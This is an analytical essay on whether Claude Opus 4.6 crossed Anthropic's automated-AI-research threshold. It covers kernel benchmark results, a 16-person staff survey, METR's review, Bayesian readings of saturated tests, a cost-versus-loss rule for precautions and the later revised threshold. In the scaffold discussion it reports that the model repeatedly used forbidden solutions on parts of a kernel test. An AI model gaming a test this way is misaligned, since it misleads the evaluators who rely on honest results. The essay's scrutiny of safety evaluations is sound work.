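For the kernel test, Anthropic estimates that an expert needs about one hour to achieve a 4-fold speed-up, about 8 hours for 200-fold and about 40 hours for 300-fold. Opus 4.6 reached at most 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work), but reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold.

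Converting the 427-fold speed-up into hours of expert work requires extending the scale past its last point, and the answer depends on how one does that. Between 200-fold and 300-fold, the expert time rises fivefold while the speed-up rises by half. If that rate continues, 427-fold corresponds to about 160 hours. If the slower rate between 4-fold and 200-fold applies instead, it corresponds to about 48 hours. The result exceeds the 40-hour mark either way, but by an uncertain margin.

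The figure is also a maximum, since Anthropic runs each test 30 times and usually reports the best score. A model with a 5% chance of reaching some mark on a single run has a 79% chance of reaching it at least once in 30. Reporting the best run helps to rule out a danger, because the model has had many chances to show the ability. But a high best score is weak evidence that the danger is real, because an employer needs a researcher who succeeds most of the time. On several tests, including this one at its 100-fold mark, the model's average score also passed, which is better evidence of a reliable skill.

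The kernel result shows that the standard scaffold was limiting the model's performance. Anthropic likewise concluded that the model might have more ability than current tools bring out. This weakens any argument based on the model's failures on other tests, since a better scaffold might have turned some of those failures into passes. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 had repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test, so a reviewer would want to check how it achieved its fastest times.

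### The staff survey

With the tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. It had set no pass mark in advance, but expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers across most kinds of work.

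Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely and two that the model could already do the job. Some of the five who gave positive answers had contradicted themselves elsewhere, for example by doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as none out of 16.

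The written comments help explain the negative answers. Staff thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job, and it sometimes finished a junior researcher's week-long task in under a day with some help. But it lacked taste, lost track of context in large codebases and was slow to revise a plan when new information came in. In an early look at how staff used the model, Anthropic also found a significant number of real tasks that it failed but a junior researcher would have found straightforward. These reports describe the job itself rather than a proxy for it, and are arguably the best evidence in the system card that the model was below the threshold.

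The headline count of yes answers is harder to use. Suppose, for illustration, that each staff member would independently have a 30% chance of saying yes about a model that had crossed the threshold and a 10% chance about one that hadn't. The first answers, with five yeses out of 16, would then be about 15 times more likely if the model had crossed. The final answers, with none out of 16, would be about 56 times more likely if it hadn't. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had crossed would move to 63% on the first answers and to 0.2% on the final ones.

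Real answers are not independent, because colleagues use the same tools and talk to each other, so both figures are too extreme. But the direction of the update depended on five conversations. The follow-up may well have corrected misunderstandings. To learn whether it also biased the count, Anthropic would have had to question some of the eleven sceptics just as closely.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that the case for this was weaker than for any earlier model. It said it was in a "gray zone" where the margin was unclear, and thought it highly probable that models in the near future could cross the threshold. The Risk Report is more confident, rating the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low" and calling the model "far from" fully automating research in key fields. The two assessments differ partly because replacing whole research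 programmes is a higher bar than replacing one junior employee.

### METR's review

METR reviewed the Risk Report's section on automated research in the spring and could see some unpublished material, including the survey questions. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but finds the evidence Anthropic presented inadequate to establish it.

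The survey's answer scale was a large part of the problem. Its lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic would have reported the same unanimous result. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as under 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The wording may also have nudged people towards low answers. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and the table with the key question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw summaries of those exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, so it treated this as a minor issue. It worried more that people may be bad at judging AI's effect on their own work,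 as its earlier trials with software developers had suggested.

In the original version of its review, published in May, METR (2026) also objected to the count of none out of 16. One of the five people had never directly said that the model was below the threshold, so the accurate result was fifteen negative answers and one unclear one. METR dropped this objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. On the illustrative rates above, leaving that person out hardly changes the 0.2%, and counting the answer as a yes raises it only to 0.8%. The miscount matters for trust in the report, but the coarse answer scale weakened the inference much more.

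METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but was also uncertain whether that alone was enough to call the risk low. Progress could speed up enormously without anyone being fully replaced, for example if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the research direction.

METR based its own view partly on evidence Anthropic shared privately, such as examples of the model's mistakes, but mostly on outside evidence. It had its own test results, including the 12-hour time horizon, and by then the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The lack of reports is fairly strong evidence, because many people had an incentive to find and announce such an ability, and a model that could do a researcher's whole job would have been hard to overlook. But this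 evidence came after release, too late to inform the February decision.

### Three readings of the saturated tests

Anthropic held that the tests no longer helped to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In Bayesian terms, a model below the threshold was nearly as likely to saturate the tests as a model above it, so the Bayes factor was close to 1. The results therefore left the probability that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold roughly unchanged, and the evidence for lowering it had to come from the survey and staff reports.

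The writer Zvi Mowshowitz found this too convenient. Mowshowitz argued that if a model aces a set of tests for some ability, evaluators should either presume it has the ability or admit that the tests were too easy. Before running a test, they should be able to say whether a model that passed everything would have the ability. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on the system card, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic kept moving past its own thresholds and then decided on the basis of "vibes".

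Ryan Greenblatt had considered the same question about Claude Opus 4.5 a few months earlier. Greenblatt agreed that the model was very likely below the threshold, but thought the system card was weak evidence for this. Greenblatt's confidence came mainly from METR's time horizons and from assuming that Opus 4.5 was an ordinary step up from earlier models and not a big increase in scale. Greenblatt would have been much less sure with only the system card to go on.

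None of the three gave numbers for these quantities. The numbers below are invented to show how the arguments differ, and they apply Greenblatt's reasoning to Opus 4.6. They cover only the saturated tests, not the survey.

| Reading | Prior | Chance of saturating the tests if above the threshold | Chance if below | Bayes factor | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: the tests stopped helping | 10% | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 12% |
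| Mowshowitz: presume the ability if the tests were good | 10% | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 51% |
| Mowshowitz: otherwise, the tests were too easy | 10% | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Greenblatt: continuity and outside measurements | 2% | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 2.4% |
| Greenblatt, with the system card alone | 20% | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 23% |

Anthropic's reading and the presumption of ability differ only in the probability that a model below the threshold saturates the tests. Greenblatt's reading uses the same Bayes factor as Anthropic's but a lower prior. More benchmark results of the same kind would therefore do little to settle a disagreement between Greenblatt and someone who doubted that progress was continuous. The two would need to argue about how Anthropic trained the model.

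The evidence suggests that a model below the threshold had a high chance of saturating the tests. Most of the marks represent 4 to 8 hours of work, and Opus 4.5 had already passed the second suite. If Greenblatt and METR were right about Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, both models were below the threshold and still got past much of the testing. That puts Anthropic in the second situation Mowshowitz described, where the tests were too easy. Anthropic more or less conceded this when it retired the first suite.

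A rule-out test offers protection only while models fail it, and a defender of Anthropic could say it was never meant to do more. Once models pass, the developer needs something else ready, and Anthropic had a survey of 16 people. Greenblatt had recommended adding tasks that take a person a week or two. Models would have failed some of these, and Anthropic could have learned from the failures. Greenblatt had also warned, about the survey on Opus 4.5, that if even a quarter of staff thought a model could do a junior researcher's job, that would be strong evidence that it could. In the survey on Opus 4.6, 31% initially thought so.

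Despite the criticism, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model with its existing safeguards. To Mowshowitz, the results looked like those of a model close to the threshold but not yet there, slightly over some marks and short of others. Mowshowitz disagreed more sharply about how sure Anthropic had to be that the model had not reached ASL-4, the next safety level. Mowshowitz wrote that "you need to rule out ASL-4, not deem it unlikely", and that a 10% chance of having reached it should count as having reached it.

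### When a low probability justifies a precaution

Whether 10% is the right cutoff depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Suppose a precaution costs C, which the developer pays whether or not it turns out to be needed. If the model has crossed the threshold and the developer has done nothing, the loss is L. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed. Taking the precaution costs C for certain, while going without it costs p × L on average. The developer should act when the first is smaller:

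act if p > C/L

If a missed crossing would be ten times as bad as the precaution, the cutoff is 10%, which is Mowshowitz's figure, and if it would be a hundred times as bad, the cutoff is 1%. The survey asked staff whether the chance was above 50%. Using 50% as the cutoff for action would make sense only if a missed crossing were just twice as bad as the precaution, which is hard to believe of a threshold that concerns catastrophic risk.

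The formula applies when the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction e of the loss, the cutoff rises to C/(e × L). For example, a precaution that prevents half the loss and costs a twentieth of it is worth taking when the probability is above 10%, rather than 5%.

With the illustrative figures and a 10% cutoff, Anthropic would act on its own probability of 12% but not on Greenblatt's 2.4%. With a 2% cutoff, everyone in the table would act, so the argument about the prior would no longer affect the decision. Under the same rule, a test has no value for the decision if the developer would do the same thing whether the model passed or failed. A perfect test would let a developer skip the precaution whenever the model was below the threshold, so a developer that would otherwise act should pay up to (1 − p) × C for it. At a probability of 12%, that is 88% of the cost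 of the precaution.

Some precautions are much more burdensome than others, so the same probability that a model has crossed a threshold can justify some and not others. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to halt development temporarily. A halt would badly set back a company in a close race, so only a high probability would justify one. Writing a safety case takes little work, so a much lower probability would justify it. Opus 4.6 already had the required security, so the safety case was most of what Anthropic would have had to add if it had declared the threshold crossed.

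When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to prepare a sabotage risk report to the AI R&D-4 standard for every more capable frontier model, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of ability. It published the report on Opus 4.6 a few days after releasing the model. Anthropic therefore met the threshold's main requirement even though it said the model had not crossed the threshold. This follows the rule for cases where the probability is uncertain and the precaution takes little effort.

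OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse websites and run code. OpenAI treated the system as having reached its "High" level of biological capability and turned on the safeguards for that level, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

L is a guess, and a large enough guess justifies any precaution at any probability. This is a real weakness when the precaution is burdensome. A developer can at least work backwards from its decision. If it declines to act at 12%, it implies that the loss from a missed crossing would be less than about eight times the burden of the precaution, and outsiders can ask whether it believes that.

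### The revised threshold

Anthropic has since changed what it measures. The version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, as Cotra summarises it, sets the automated-research threshold at overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. For a model to cross it, Anthropic must observe or expect that rate, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

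The change answers METR's objection that progress could accelerate dramatically before anyone was fully replaced. It also no longer relies on a single graded set of tasks, so a perfect score doesn't prevent the evaluator from reaching an answer. But the evaluator now has to measure a rate of progress, choose a baseline and find the cause, and each step is open to dispute.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered gains. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company saw signs that its models' ability to do automated research was accelerating. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had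 not crossed the threshold because the company had not seen a sustained doubling of pace that it could attribute to AI, and because the model was not close to substituting for its researchers, especially senior ones. The second reason bears only on full automation, but Anthropic's description of the danger also includes models that "otherwise dramatically accelerate" research without replacing anyone.

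In November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, METR published its estimate that the company was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's investigation or seen the redacted evidence, compared METR's report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had probably already crossed the threshold. Anthropic nevertheless decided that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not trigger it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted Anthropic's judgements on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment, but objected to its decision on this threshold.

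Some of the disagreement may be due to wording. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the overall pace is 1.9× the old one, AI's share of the increase alone would bring the pace to about 1.7×. Under Cotra's summary, the total has to reach 2× and AI has to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's September phrase, an "AI-attributable 2× acceleration", could mean that AI's contribution alone has to reach 2×, which would require a total of 2.25× if AI's share stayed at 80%.

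METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes both figures. Treating its estimate as a log-normal distribution with a median of 1.9 gives about a 37% chance that the pace has at least doubled and a 14% chance that it has reached 2.25 times the earlier rate. The baseline adds further doubt, because METR compared the past year with an average over an earlier period, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. The policy's ratio would be smaller if progress was faster during part of that period, and larger if AI was already helping then.

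Both probabilities are above 10%. A developer that used Mowshowitz's cutoff would therefore take the precautions now, whichever wording it thought was right.
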